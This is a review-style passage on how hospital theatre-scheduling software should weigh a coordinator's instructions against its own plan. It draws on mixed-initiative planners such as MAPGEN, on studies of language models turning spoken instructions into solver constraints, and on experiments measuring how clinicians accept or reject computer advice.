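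*Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi, 2026) counts supervising robots as nursing work. A robot can carry supplies or disinfect a room, but a nurse has to spend time supervising it, and the model subtracts that time from patient care. In a test with eight nurses and two robots, this deduction caused the entire remaining shortage of nursing cover. Theatre planners could account for the coordinator's time in the same way. If the coordinator has to answer 20 questions from a planner in a shift, at two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes of the coordinator's time.

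One nurse-scheduling program plans ahead, commits only to the first day, and then plans again from the new situation. In a synthetic week with 24 nurses, the total weighted shortage was 413 when it planned one day ahead, 423 when it planned two days ahead and 434 with a single plan for the whole week. One synthetic week isn't enough to tell which is best in general. The program also keeps a record between rounds of who worked last night, so that nobody gets a forbidden morning shift just because a new planning period has begun. An operating theatre planner similarly needs to carry over pins, their reasons and how often each patient has already been postponed.

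*A Human-Centered Dynamic Scheduling Architecture for Collaborative Application* (Pupa, Van Dijk and Secchi, 2021) describes a scheduler that lets a worker change the schedule during a job shared with a robot arm. The worker can take over one of the robot's tasks or give the robot one of their own, and the scheduler processes these requests before the robot's. Otherwise, it mostly rearranges the robot's tasks, because frequent changes to a person's list cause confusion. In a laboratory trial, one round of rescheduling took four milliseconds, and the job took 79 seconds instead of 85. There was no user study.

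The designers let a worker's request break the program's limit on heavy lifting because the program can compensate in the next job. When a slow lift pushed the worker's average load to 1.7, above the limit of 1.1, the program assigned the worker no lifting in the next job. That is reasonable for lifting, but a later schedule can't make up for a patient's missed start deadline. The robot can also stop halfway through a task when the worker takes over, whereas a surgeon can't simply stop one patient's operation because another has arrived.

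### Late data and constant reshuffling

Replanning quickly doesn't help if the information arrives late. If nobody enters D until minute 125, B's operation has already started and the best remaining order is B, D, A. The delay does as much harm as keeping the pin would have. Better forecasts solve only part of the problem. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that predicting durations more accurately doesn't automatically produce a better schedule or shorter waits.

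Overruns are especially hard to plan around. Once an operation passes its expected duration, van Essen and colleagues' simulation treats it as ending at the current time until it actually ends. If C is still in theatre at minute 130, the next case's expected start is 130, and five minutes later it is 135. Staff who followed each update would keep getting ready for a start that didn't happen. The planner should at least mark such times as unknown and show how old each patient's observations are.

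Small changes in the data can also make the order flip back and forth. Take only A and B, and suppose the estimate for A's operation keeps changing between 35 and 45 minutes. A should go first when the estimate is 35 minutes and B when it is 45, and each switch saves 15. Each change is correct by the planner's figures, but making all of them would exhaust the ward's staff.

A simple remedy is to change the order only if the gain exceeds a threshold, say 30. Tewari finds that when every revision carries a penalty, it can be best to keep a plan that one would never choose if starting over. As repairs accumulate, it eventually becomes better to rebuild the plan. A planner with a threshold should therefore compare the current schedule with the best one available. If it measured only the gain from each new event, ten missed improvements of 25 each would leave the schedule 250 worse without any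 of them passing the threshold.

### When no usable schedule arrives

A more detailed model can produce a worse schedule if the solver runs out of time. Van Essen and colleagues stopped their exact solver after ten minutes. With start times in 15-minute steps, it found the best schedule for 22 of the 27 days. With five-minute steps, which allow more precise schedules, it did so for only four days, and its results were worse overall.

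A schedule can score well and still be unusable. Doneda and colleagues ran their full model on 120 patients with a 900-second limit. The resulting schedule scored within about 7.5% of the best possible, but it left one of the two theatres empty and gave the other a single patient. They therefore switched to an approximate method. A hospital's planner should check for such obvious faults before it shows anyone a schedule.

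If no usable schedule is ready when staff must act, the safest fallback is usually the last plan they agreed on, because they already know it. But that plan, B then A, doesn't include D. Adding D at the end gives a penalty of 1,470, compared with 1,320 if D goes first and the others stay in order. The fallback therefore needs a rule for new patients that staff can apply without the computer. Leiden's rule that the most urgent class takes the first free theatre would work for the clearest cases, but the coordinator has to choose where the other patients go in the order.

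The old plan must also be available when the software is down. A printed copy showing when the plan was last agreed is enough, as long as staff cross out finished cases and write changes on it. Once the planner is running again, someone must enter what happened during the outage before it computes anything, or it may schedule a patient who is already in recovery.

Handover between supervisors can cause a similar problem. Suppose the coordinator who pinned B goes home at minute 90. If the pin lapses automatically, the new coordinator loses whatever the first one knew about B. If it stays, it may remain in force for hours even though nobody on duty can explain it. Neither the Isala simulation nor the trial with the robot arm included a change of supervisor, so there are no test results to guide the choice.

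A short review at handover would deal with most of this. The planner lists each active pin with its reason, author and current effect on the schedule, and the new coordinator confirms or removes it. With only B's pin on the list, this takes less than a minute, and the first coordinator is still there to explain it. Pins that nobody has reviewed should stay in force until the next patient has to be fetched, because staff may already be acting on them. After that, the planner should prompt the coordinator again. If the new coordinator is busy with an emergency, a named deputy needs the authority to respond.

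## Planning systems built to take human instructions

Since the 1990s, engineers have built planners that let people change the plan while it is being made. In this approach, called mixed-initiative planning, either the person or the program may propose the next change, building on the other's changes. In an operating department, the coordinator might put operation C first, the planner might then move operation B to another theatre, and the coordinator might accept that move or undo it. Sooner or later, a person's change breaks a condition that the program enforces, so every such system contains a precedence rule, even if its designers never called it that.

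### How MAPGEN planned a rover's day

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004. For each day on Mars, the operations team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose the next observations and turn them into commands. Scientists requested more than a rover could do, so that none of its time or power would go to waste. An operator then used a program called MAPGEN to fit the requests into a plan, and had to defend that plan at an approval meeting. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who built the program, describe it in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*.

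MAPGEN displays one start time for each activity but stores a range of possible start times. It records limits on the gaps between events, such as "these two measurements must be at least 30 minutes apart", and uses them to calculate the earliest and latest time each activity can start. Each start time in that range belongs to at least one complete plan that satisfies all the timing limits.

Suppose the theatre has staff for 240 minutes and the three patients are scheduled in the order A, B, C. The operations take 210 minutes, which leaves 30 to spare, so A can start between minutes 0 and 30, B between 30 and 60, and C between 90 and 120. If the coordinator drags B to minute 50, the program pushes C to minute 110 and doesn't move A. If the coordinator tries to drag C to minute 0, the program stops the move at minute 90. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

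To put C first, the coordinator would need a "super-move", which depends on where each constraint comes from. Some of MAPGEN's constraints are safety rules, such as not moving the arm while the rover is driving. Others are the scientists' requirements for that day. The rest are orderings the program chose when two activities couldn't overlap. A super-move temporarily relaxes only these orderings. The program takes the activity out of the plan, waits for the operator to drop it at a chosen time, and searches for a plan that puts it as close as possible to that time. If it finds none, the old plan stays.

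In MAPGEN, an instruction therefore overrides the planner's own choices but not the safety rules or the scientists' requirements. In the theatre, the order A, B, C is only the planner's choice, so "C first" would override it, but would not override a start deadline for B.

After each change, MAPGEN tries to keep the other activities close to their previous times. If C moves to minute 0, the order C, A, B shifts A and B by a total of 240 minutes, and C, B, A shifts them by 270, so a planner that minimized the total shift would choose C, A, B. However, MAPGEN treats the operator's placement as a preferred time rather than a pin, and may move the activity later if a constraint requires it. Users asked for a way to mark part of the plan as untouchable, which would have given them both pins and a frozen window.

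The operator could also choose how much to delegate. "Plan all" left everything to the program. "Plan selected goals" added a few chosen observations to the existing plan, and "place selected goals" added a single activity near a time that the operator suggested. "Plan all" fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. They couldn't explain the structure of the resulting plans at the approval meeting, and the plans often didn't reflect preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators mostly built the plan a few observations at a time. This took more steps, but they understood the result and had a usable plan at almost any moment.

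A theatre coordinator has the same reason to work in small steps, because surgeons will ask why their patients have moved in the schedule. But the coordinator may have only two minutes to decide while a patient waits outside the theatre, which is far less time than the rover team had.

To respond quickly, MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and rejected any activity that needed more. It could therefore leave out an observation that would have fitted, because it was hard to place. This shortcut would be dangerous in a hospital, where the hardest patient to schedule may be the one who needs the most staff and equipment. A hospital planner that used it would at least have to list every patient it had failed to schedule.

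### What the operators couldn't do

Bresina and colleagues write that the clearest lesson from MAPGEN was the need for better explanations, especially when the program would not place an activity where the operator wanted it. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, much as modern solvers do. Operators found these lists useful when they edited the day's requirements. But when they were building the plan itself, a list could contain hundreds of constraints, many of them about low-level steps the operator had never seen. Only the developers used those lists, to debug the program.

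The builders then shortened the lists, first by merging low-level steps that mattered only for how long an activity lasted, then by merging chains of durations and daily requirements that the operator already knew. On examples from the mission, this made the lists about ten times shorter. Even at that rate, a list of 300 constraints would still have about 30 entries, which is too many for someone with a queue of urgent patients.

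Operators also had no proper way to express a preference. Scientists could require three atmospheric images to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but they couldn't add that wider spacing was better. They could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but not ask for it to be close to noon. The workaround was to tighten and loosen the hard limits until the plan looked right, which took too long. A coordinator with only hard constraints would have the same problem and would probably enter "C must start by 14:05" when they meant "the sooner the better".

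MAPGEN also always kept its plan free of conflicts, because its method of computing ranges didn't work on a plan that had them. Users sometimes wanted to break a constraint temporarily while they rearranged the plan. The team designed a way to switch constraints off and on again but never built it.

### When an instruction breaks a rule

Neptune, a later planning system, marks conflicts in red. Users can lock or forbid an activity, and can even continue in a direction that the program has marked as a dead end. Berry and colleagues explain that the program then looks for solutions by taking each task in a conflict, trying nearby alternatives, and checking whether they remove the conflict or create new ones. It does this in the background, so some solutions may be ready before the user asks.

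Comirem, a resource-assignment tool that Smith, Hildum and Crimm described in 2005, lets users override a limit in its model when they know the limit is wrong. According to Berry and colleagues, Comirem can schedule only fully detailed plans, whereas Neptune can also schedule partly detailed ones.

Suppose again that B must start by minute 100, which rules out starting with C, and that the coordinator drags C to minute 0. Under MAPGEN's rule, the deadline holds and C moves to minute 60, the closest it can get to minute 0, so the order is B, C, A. Under Neptune's rule, C goes first, B appears in red as 20 minutes late, and the program looks for another theatre. Under Comirem's rule, C goes first because the coordinator's knowledge is presumed to be more reliable than the record. Comirem's result is the best of the three if B's deadline is out of date and the worst if the coordinator has forgotten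 about B.

An instruction may also arrive when nobody can carry it out. In *Mixed-initiative planning, replanning and execution*, Chrpa, Pinto and colleagues (2017) describe a planner for fleets of underwater vehicles. A human coordinator can change the tasks during a mission, and the planner then reallocates them among the vehicles. Because communication with a vehicle may fail while it is working, the planner makes each vehicle return regularly to a safe spot. A new instruction may have to wait until the vehicle is back. More frequent returns would let the coordinator's changes take effect sooner but leave less time for the work.

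Chrpa's team tested its design at sea in a mine-hunting exercise, and MAPGEN helped to run two rovers on Mars, so both designs are feasible. But a working system is weak evidence for its precedence rule. Bresina and colleagues don't compare MAPGEN's rule with another one, or with planning by hand. The rovers outlived their design lifetime, but that does very little to show whether the operator or the program should win a disagreement.

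### Army pilots in a simulator

A German study came closer to a comparison by switching the planner's help on and off. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Strenzke, 2019) tested a mission planner with eight German Army helicopter pilots who had 830 to 5,100 hours of flying experience. In a simulator, each pilot commanded a helicopter that carried troops into hostile territory while three drones photographed the route ahead. Partway through, a new order arrived and a landing site or route came under threat, so the pilot had to replan in flight.

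The pilot gave the drones their tasks one at a time. With the assistant switched on, the program completed the pilot's plan in the background and pointed out missing tasks, or occasionally proposed a whole new plan. It didn't flag tasks that it rated as inefficient, so the pilot's instructions stood.

The assistant had no significant effect on how well the drones scouted the route. Pilots rated time pressure at 8.3% of the scale with the assistant and 13.7% without it. They also knew more about what the drones were doing, although they already knew most of it without help. Overall workload didn't differ significantly. The two positive results are uncertain because every mission with the assistant took place over southern Germany and every mission without it took place over northern Germany, and the pilots may have found one area easier. The second pilot's software also changed along with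 the assistant.

Pilots followed 55 of the 74 pieces of advice and accepted 14 of the 17 proposals. Strenzke takes these rates as a sign that the advice and proposals were good, but people also accept bad advice. Strenzke also reports that some pilots rejected most proposals, including helpful ones, while others accepted clearly second-best ones.

The most interesting result comes from the program's own calculations. Each time a pilot entered a task, one copy of the planner completed the plan around the pilot's tasks, and another copy ignored them and planned from scratch:

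| | Planning around the pilot's tasks | Ignoring the pilot's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Times only this copy found a plan soon enough | 43 | 117 |
| Average time to first plan (s) | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Average time to best plan (s) | 92.8 | 74.5 |
| Average cost of best plan | 4,542 | 9 |

The pilots' instructions appear to have made the plans slower to compute. They also made the plans score much worse, but the planner's model didn't include the risk that the main route might be dangerous. The planner assumed that the helicopter would fly that route, so it sent as many drones there as it could. Pilots usually sent two drones along the main route and one along an alternative in case the main route turned out to be dangerous, and the model counted this sensible precaution as waste. Strenzke didn't measure whether the precaution helped, so the pilots' plans may or may not have been better. Similarly,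 the 240 points that "C first" adds to the schedule's cost may be misleading if the scheduler's model leaves out the reason for the instruction.

The planner could also produce plans that scored badly under its own model. In one early version, it had troops march for hours to their target while the helicopter stood by. The model penalized marching heavily but allowed it, and the planner hadn't found a better plan in time. The pilots saw a plan with no pick-up or drop-off and had no idea why. A single instruction, "take these troops by helicopter", would have solved the problem, and the planner could have processed it, but the pilots had no way to enter it on the cockpit display. Strenzke later fixed the model by limiting how far troops could march.

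The pilots said they would wait about 35 seconds for a plan when replanning in hostile territory. On average, the program produced its first plan well within that time and its best plan well after it. An operating-theatre planner could also show a rough order first and improve it while staff prepare the next patient, provided the improvements don't keep changing which patient is next.

### From a sentence to a constraint

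All of these systems require users to click, drag or fill in fields. A coordinator on the phone would rather say "C first, and don't let B slip past three". Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can turn such a sentence into input for a planner, which is a much better use of them than having them write the schedule themselves.

In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems in ordinary English, including nurse rosters, without access to a solver or other tools. The best model met all the hard constraints in 55.9% of cases, and the average across models was 15.2%. Rewording a problem without changing its meaning also changed the results, and reordering the constraints had the clearest effect. Newer models may score higher, but a hospital can't have a schedule that depends on the order in which the coordinator mentions deadlines.

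Another approach leaves the scheduling to a solver. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), the same two researchers had the model write only a compact description of the tasks, resources, constraints and goals. Conventional software converted this into input for the solver, which then searched for a schedule. On 300 problems, every smaller model they tested produced more workable schedules this way.

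*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (2026) describes a clinical trial run of the first arrangement, in which ChatGPT 5.4 wrote the schedules without a solver. A separate check rejected any schedule that broke a hard constraint. This check is useful with any planner, but it can't detect a misunderstood instruction. If the coordinator says "C first" and the model misinterprets it as "B first", the order B, A, C still passes the check.

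Most studies measure how often the translation is right using written word problems, which already contain all the necessary numbers. *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process* (2026) tests a system that looks up relevant material before it translates. The system got 72% of the problems right on NL4OPT, a well-known set, and 56% on MAMO Complex, a harder one, compared with 40% and 32% for a simpler version. All four scores are multiples of 4%, which would fit tests of only 25 problems each, so they may be imprecise. An earlier model trained specifically for this task reached 85.7% on NL4OPT but only 37.4% on MAMO Complex.

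*OptiMind* (2025) cites analyses that found missing data, ambiguous wording and wrong answers in the tests, so some translations marked as errors may be correct. However, real work is probably harder than the tests. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), Liu, Atarashi and colleagues added misleading data and left out figures that the model had to calculate or predict, and accuracy fell substantially. An operating-theatre planner faces both problems, because a patient's file contains many irrelevant numbers and the planner has to estimate the length of the next operation from past ones.

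An instruction like "C first" is much shorter than a word problem, and the planner already has a model of the day, so a translator only has to add one constraint. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) and *Automated Conversion of Static to Dynamic Scheduler via Natural Language* (2024) take this approach. But short instructions omit more. The translator has to determine which patient "the hip in bay four" is, and whether "first" means next in this theatre or next in any theatre. Accuracy on word problems doesn't measure how often it would get these wrong in a hospital.

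A translation that a solver accepts may still be wrong. *DScheLLM* (2026) turns events on a factory floor, such as a machine closing for maintenance, into input for a solver. All of its outputs were compatible with the solver, but a well-formed constraint about the wrong machine would be too. *SAC-Opt* (2025) notes that most existing methods can't verify whether the generated code has the intended meaning. Its method reconstructs the problem that the code describes and corrects the code where that problem differs from the original.

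### Reading the instruction back

The simplest way to check that a system has understood an instruction is to ask the person who gave it. In *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users write rules for a plan in their own words and label each one as hard or soft. The program translates each hard rule into formal logic and back into English, then shows the result to the user, who can keep the rule or delete it and try again. It produces plans and checks them against the rules only after this step. *TRACE-CS* (2024), a system that explains university course schedules, has users confirm its interpretation of a question before it computes an answer.

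The labels address a common error, in which the program treats a preference as a rule. In *VeriPlan* (2025), the predecessor of U-Define, users set each rule's strictness on a slider, and they struggled to choose a value or understand its effect. "Must" and "should" are easier to tell apart. A coordinator could choose between them by answering a single question, "Must C go first, or is it enough to move C up?"

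Lee's team tested the translation on 36 hard rules that participants had written for holidays, recipes and weddings. They report an accuracy of 83.12%, which is the average character-by-character similarity between the program's text and a researcher's translation, not the share of rules translated correctly. A single wrong letter could change patient B to patient C and barely affect the score.

The individual errors are more useful:

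- **Names.** In 13 cases, the program used a wrong name for something in the plan, such as "mom external battery charger" instead of "mom takes battery charger".
- **Scope.** In four cases, it dropped a logical connection. A rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking became a rule that the cook must get a snack at some point.
- **Extra detail.** In four cases, it added unnecessary information to a name.

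It made no errors with words such as "before" and "until", which is encouraging for a scheduler, though the sample is small.

The dropped connection would matter in a theatre. "Keep B back while theatre 2 is closed" could become "keep B back", and B would go on waiting after the theatre had reopened. To correct wrong names, Lee and colleagues suggest matching each name to the closest one in the plan, which they estimate would raise the similarity to 94.32%, but this could make errors worse when the names are patients'. A planner can reject a name that isn't on the list, whereas replacing it with the nearest listed name could apply the instruction to the wrong patient. None of the tests described here measured how often a model confuses two patients, so a hospital would have to test that itself, using similar surnames and patients who have moved beds.

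If the theatre is empty and three patients are waiting at the original weights, a ten-second read-back adds 1.5 to the schedule's total penalty. Needlessly putting C first adds 240. The read-back therefore makes up for the delay if it prevents one such error in every 160 instructions.

If a language model also writes the read-back, it may turn a faulty constraint into the sentence the coordinator expected to see. A fixed template, filled in from the constraint itself, avoids this. The template should also state the consequences: "C next in theatre 1. A starts at 15:00 and B at 15:30." A coordinator who meant a different patient is more likely to notice the mistake there than in a polite paraphrase of the original request.

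Users can also question the system. *CP-Model-Zoo* (2025) mentions OptiChat, which lets users ask in plain language why an optimisation model has no solution or how a change would affect it. MAPGEN's operators wanted similar answers, such as what they would have to drop to gain more time for the rover's arm. These answers are reliable only if the calculations behind them are, so the solver should produce the figures and the language model should only put them into words.

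### When the instruction changes halfway

When a coordinator changes "C first" to "no, A, C's bloods aren't back", the program may already have acted on the first instruction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on this problem with 165 tasks on websites, such as shopping or finding a route. During each task, usually after about 60% of the steps, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

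Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six, reached the corrected goal in a little over half of the tasks. The weakest managed fewer than a quarter of those with an added requirement. These figures reflect both website use and the handling of interruptions, because a model that can't use a website will also fail after an interruption. An added requirement rarely spoiled a task that the model would otherwise have completed; this happened between one and five times per model. Most failures were on tasks that the model failed with or without the added requirement.

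Success rates rose with the number of user interruptions, from 21% with one to 42% with three for Claude Opus 4.5. Each message gave the model more of the information it needed, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions themselves help. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did slightly worse after the third message than after the second.

In a typical failure, a user asked a model for the walking and driving times to a university, then changed the starting point. The model could acknowledge the change, but it left the old starting point in the route form and reported the times for the old journey. A scheduling assistant in a theatre could make the same mistake by replying "A is next" while the theatre's list still has C at the top.

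A planner has an advantage over a website here because it can store each instruction as a separate entry. When the coordinator withdraws "C first", the program deletes that entry and recomputes the schedule, so the language model does not have to work out which of its earlier steps no longer apply. The program should then base its confirmation on the new schedule, not the conversation, so that the coordinator sees the same order as the staff fetching the patient.

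## Experiments with people who share a schedule with a computer

A planner can interpret the instruction "C first" correctly and still rank a different order higher. Whether the coordinator should then have the last word depends partly on how well people judge a computer's advice. They can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). A coordinator who accepts every suggestion avoids under-reliance but won't catch a bad schedule.

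Researchers have measured both errors among theatre staff and labour-ward clinicians, and have studied related problems among people supervising simulated vehicles. In the main experiments, the human made the final decision, so these experiments mostly test that one rule.

### Theatre staff with and without recommendations

*Operating Room Managerial Decision-Making on the Day of Surgery* (Dexter, Willemsen-Dunlap and Lee, 2007) describes an experiment with 45 staff at an academic hospital: 12 anaesthesiologists, 15 nurses, and 18 housekeepers and anaesthesia assistants. Each person worked through nine scenarios on paper, with no time limit. Every scenario required a choice about two theatres, such as which one to help first or whether to move an operation from one to the other.

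Everyone had an up-to-date printed schedule. They also saw a status display, a command display, both or neither, chosen at random. The status display was a picture of a sign above each theatre door, showing the expected overrun and delay. The command display was a picture of a pager with a recommended action.

An answer counted as correct if it followed the ordered priorities that Dexter's team had proposed, which put overrun above waiting. Participants had just seen a ten-minute slide presentation on these priorities and received a one-page summary. In four scenarios, the decision depended on overrun and the recommendation was right:

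| Seen besides the printed schedule | People | Correct overrun decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| Status display | 14 | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Command display | 10 | 27 of 40 | 68% |
| Both | 14 | 33 of 56 | 59% |

Staff without a recommendation got 31 of 84 decisions right, or 37%, when tossing a coin would have got about half. People who simply don't know the answer should score near 50%. A score well below that suggests that they were following a different rule, and Dexter and colleagues think it was to keep each theatre as busy as possible at every moment. (The 84 answers came from only 21 people, so the statistical evidence is weaker than if 84 people had each answered once.)

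One scenario resembles a decision from a real surgery centre. The last operation of the day was due to start at 4 p.m. and take an hour and a half, in a theatre staffed until 6 p.m. Someone moved it to another theatre so that it could start earlier, which looks efficient to anyone watching a single theatre. But the second theatre was staffed only until 3:30 p.m., and the nurses had to stay late because nobody was free to relieve them.

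The status display made no measurable difference, even though the experiment's design favoured it. The display showed the numbers staff needed for the decision and left out every other theatre. Staff apparently had the facts but were pursuing a different aim.

Recommendations raised the share of correct decisions to 60 of 96, or 63%. In the other 36, staff rejected the right answer even though it was printed in front of them. Whether that counts as under-reliance depends on whether the hospital really considers avoiding overruns more important than reducing waiting. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unlikely to be useful to a hospital with so much spare theatre time that it rarely overruns.

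### A habit that training didn't change

*A Psychological Basis for Anesthesiologists' Operating Room Managerial Decision-Making* (Dexter, Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports on an attempt at one hospital to teach staff who followed the wrong rule to follow the right one. The surgical department had planned staff for three theatres on nights and weekends. One anaesthesiologist in the building could cover two theatres, and a colleague on call at home could cover the third. Whenever the first anaesthesiologist chose not to call the colleague in, some patients and surgeons had to wait for one of the two theatres.

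In late 2005, 31 anaesthesiologists attended 45-minute training sessions on the ordered priorities. A summary hung at the control desk, and after six weeks, anaesthesiologists began receiving e-mails after their shifts listing how long patients and surgeons had waited. Average waiting was 66 minutes a day before the training and 80 minutes afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had only eight fortnights of data after the training, so it could also have missed a modest improvement.

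Dexter and colleagues suggest that the anaesthesiologists may also have wanted to spare their coworkers a trip to the hospital, but they point out that the display experiment was about weekday staffing, which the hospital hadn't changed for nine years.

Their other observational study is less convincing. Anaesthesiologists working outside the theatres could page a waiting patient if they were ready to start early. They paged all 11 patients whose anaesthetics began at least half an hour early, but only three of the 12 whose anaesthetics began early by less than that. Dexter and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors wanted to fill their time. But paging a patient is one way to make a case start early, so the pattern could appear whatever the doctors' motive.

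If people do have this habit, a rule that human instructions always override the planner would let it affect the schedule, and a training session might not remove it.

### When the recommendation was wrong

In the other part of the display experiment, three recommendations were deliberately wrong because they left out something that staff could read in the scenario:

| What the recommendation left out | Correct with recommendation | Correct without |
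|---|---|---|
| The surgeon had been called to the emergency department | 58% | 86% |
| The previous patient in one theatre had bled heavily | 46% | 48% |
| The nurse lacked the skills for a tumour operation at night | 79% | 81% |

The first error endangered nobody, but staff who saw the recommendation did much worse than those who didn't. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 18 experiments, so the evidence is only suggestive. The printed schedule and the status display pointed to the same wrong answer, but 86% of the staff who had only these noticed that the surgeon was away. Staff seem to find a recommended action more persuasive than the figures behind it.

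Dexter and colleagues report a similar result from aviation. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots information about ice on a simulated aircraft. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots who had only raw data, particularly if a display also gave instructions.

Dexter and colleagues conclude that staff "appropriately ignored advice" in the two safety scenarios, which is a generous reading of the results. About four in five people noticed that the nurse lacked the right skills, whether or not they had seen the recommendation. But in the bleeding scenario, where a housekeeper had to choose which theatre to clean first, more than half of each group chose the one that the study counted as wrong. The similar scores with and without the recommendation suggest that it made little difference on average, but they don't show that staff recognised the danger.

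Staff may have missed the significance of the bleeding, or they may have disagreed that it made cleaning that theatre first a safety matter. The study, with 24 people in one group and 21 in the other, was also too small to rule out that the recommendation lowered the share of correct answers by as much as 30 percentage points.

A rule that lets staff override the planner on safety grounds works only if they notice the safety problem. Someone who chose the wrong theatre in that scenario would not have known to object. A planner could help by prompting staff with a specific question before it recommends which theatre to clean first, such as whether either one needs more than the usual turnover.

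Wrong advice can also damage trust in later advice. After the last scenarios, a nursing assistant said, "It would make me think twice about doing what it said." Dexter and colleagues had expected this, so they put the two unsafe recommendations at the end. The harmless error came in the middle, and recommendations helped about as much after it as before.

### What other precedence rules would have scored

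Nobody in the experiment had to follow the recommendations, but the published answers allow a rough comparison of precedence rules. The recommendation was right in six of the nine scenarios, so always following the planner would have scored 6. Staff without recommendations averaged 5.2. Those who saw them averaged 6.0, almost exactly what they would have scored by following every one. They caught 44 wrong recommendations but also rejected 43 right ones.

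(These averages come from adding up the results for each scenario. Dexter and colleagues give an average of 6.4 for the group with both displays, but their own breakdown implies 6.1.)

If staff could instead override the planner only for safety, the planner would get six of the seven scenarios that don't involve safety right. If staff used the exception in the two safety scenarios as often as they chose correctly there, the average would rise to about 7.3 correct decisions out of nine. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes nobody claims a safety problem where there isn't one, and some physicians already exaggerate urgency.

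All of these scores depend on how often the planner is right, which the experimenters chose. Staff accepted 70% of the right recommendations and rejected 61% of the wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same, the results would be:

| Share of recommendations that are right | Correct if the planner always wins | Correct if staff may overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 67% | 67% | 67% |
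| 95% | 95% | 70% |

If the planner is right 95% of the time, letting these staff overrule it would do far more harm than good. However, the table counts every mistake equally, even though half an hour of overtime is much less serious than giving a patient a nurse who lacks the necessary skills. It also compares people and the planner only on questions for which both had a clear right answer. A coordinator who has just seen patient C would know things that the participants in a paper exercise couldn't.

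The rate at which people accept a computer's advice would probably change with its accuracy, but it may not change enough. Dexter and colleagues summarise an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people diagnosed pump failures with the help of a command display. They agreed with the display 70% of the time when it was 60% accurate, 78% when it was 80% accurate, and 83% when it was always right. They relied on the least accurate display more than its accuracy justified, and they still rejected about one in six diagnoses from the perfect one.

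In another experiment that Dexter and colleagues cite, people used a display to help them find a camouflaged soldier in photographs of a forest. When the display was wrong, people made more mistakes if it was usually accurate than if it often erred. A hospital with a very good planner should therefore expect its coordinators to miss some of the planner's rare errors, and shouldn't treat their right to override it as a complete safeguard.

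People may also be stricter with a computer than with a colleague. In a related experiment with the same kind of photographs, participants learned that an aid made half as many errors as they did. They were more likely to ignore it if they believed it was a computer rather than another person, and they often pointed to a particular mistake it had made. That could explain why a surgeon at Leiden might accept an order more readily from a coordinator than from a screen, though the anaesthesia team leader there expected the opposite.

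### Labour-ward clinicians and a robot adviser

The staff in Dexter's experiment could take as long as they liked. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) added time pressure. They asked 24 doctors and nurses to run a simulated labour ward, assigning patients to nurses and rooms. Each person played four ten-minute sessions, each representing four hours on the ward.

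Every so often, an adviser interrupted with a recommendation, and the clinician had to accept or reject it. In two sessions the adviser was a small humanoid robot, and in the other two it was the computer, which used the same synthetic voice. Each gave good advice in one session and bad advice in the other, and the clinicians weren't told which session was which.

Apprenticeship scheduling supplied the good advice, using a model trained on more than 3,000 decisions by seven other nurses. For the bad advice, the program chose the action that the model ranked lowest, sometimes after removing the impossible ones. The results were similar for both advisers:

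| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 178 of 204 (87%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 193 of 214 (90%) |

Clinicians also trusted good advice more than bad, rating their trust at 5.2 and 3.2 respectively on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between robot and computer. This result is more reassuring than that of an earlier experiment by Robinette and colleagues, in which everyone followed a robot through a mock fire evacuation, even when it led them along unsafe routes or seemed to malfunction. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that experts may be less easily misled than novices.

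The clinicians may also have had an easier task, because some of the bad advice was absurd, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. Clinicians answered about two seconds after the adviser finished speaking, and only slightly more slowly when the advice was bad. Two seconds is long enough to notice that a bed is taken, but probably too short to notice that an otherwise sensible order relies on blood pressure readings from the morning. Gombolay and colleagues also point out that accepting "good" advice doesn't prove it was the best choice, because the model had only learned to imitate other nurses.

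These error rates make it possible to fill in the formula from Wängberg and colleagues' analysis of the off-switch game. In the earlier example, the plan was right nine times out of ten, and running it without asking gained 186 on average. Clinicians in the simulation rejected 11.4% of good advice and accepted 11.2% of bad advice, so letting them decide would gain

216 × (1 − 0.114) − 30 × 0.112 ≈ 188.

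People would beat the plan by only 2 points, a gain that an empty theatre would cancel in about 12 seconds. Dexter's theatre staff rejected 30% of right recommendations and accepted 39% of wrong ones. At those error rates, letting staff decide would gain only about 140 points. Neither calculation is enough to decide what a real coordinator should do, because both sets of error rates come from simulations in which bad advice was far more common than one plan in ten.

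### Trust that outlasts the good advice

The quality of advice can also change partway through a shift, for instance if the planner loses its connection to the ward's observations. Gombolay and colleagues could examine this because some clinicians had two sessions with good advice followed by two with bad advice, while others had the reverse.

When the computer's advice had just turned from good to bad, clinicians accepted 17.6% of it, compared with 6.7% for a group in their second session of bad advice. In the next session, the clinicians who had started with good advice accepted only 5.5%, so they seem to have adjusted within about ten minutes of play, which in a real operating theatre is long enough to start the wrong operation.

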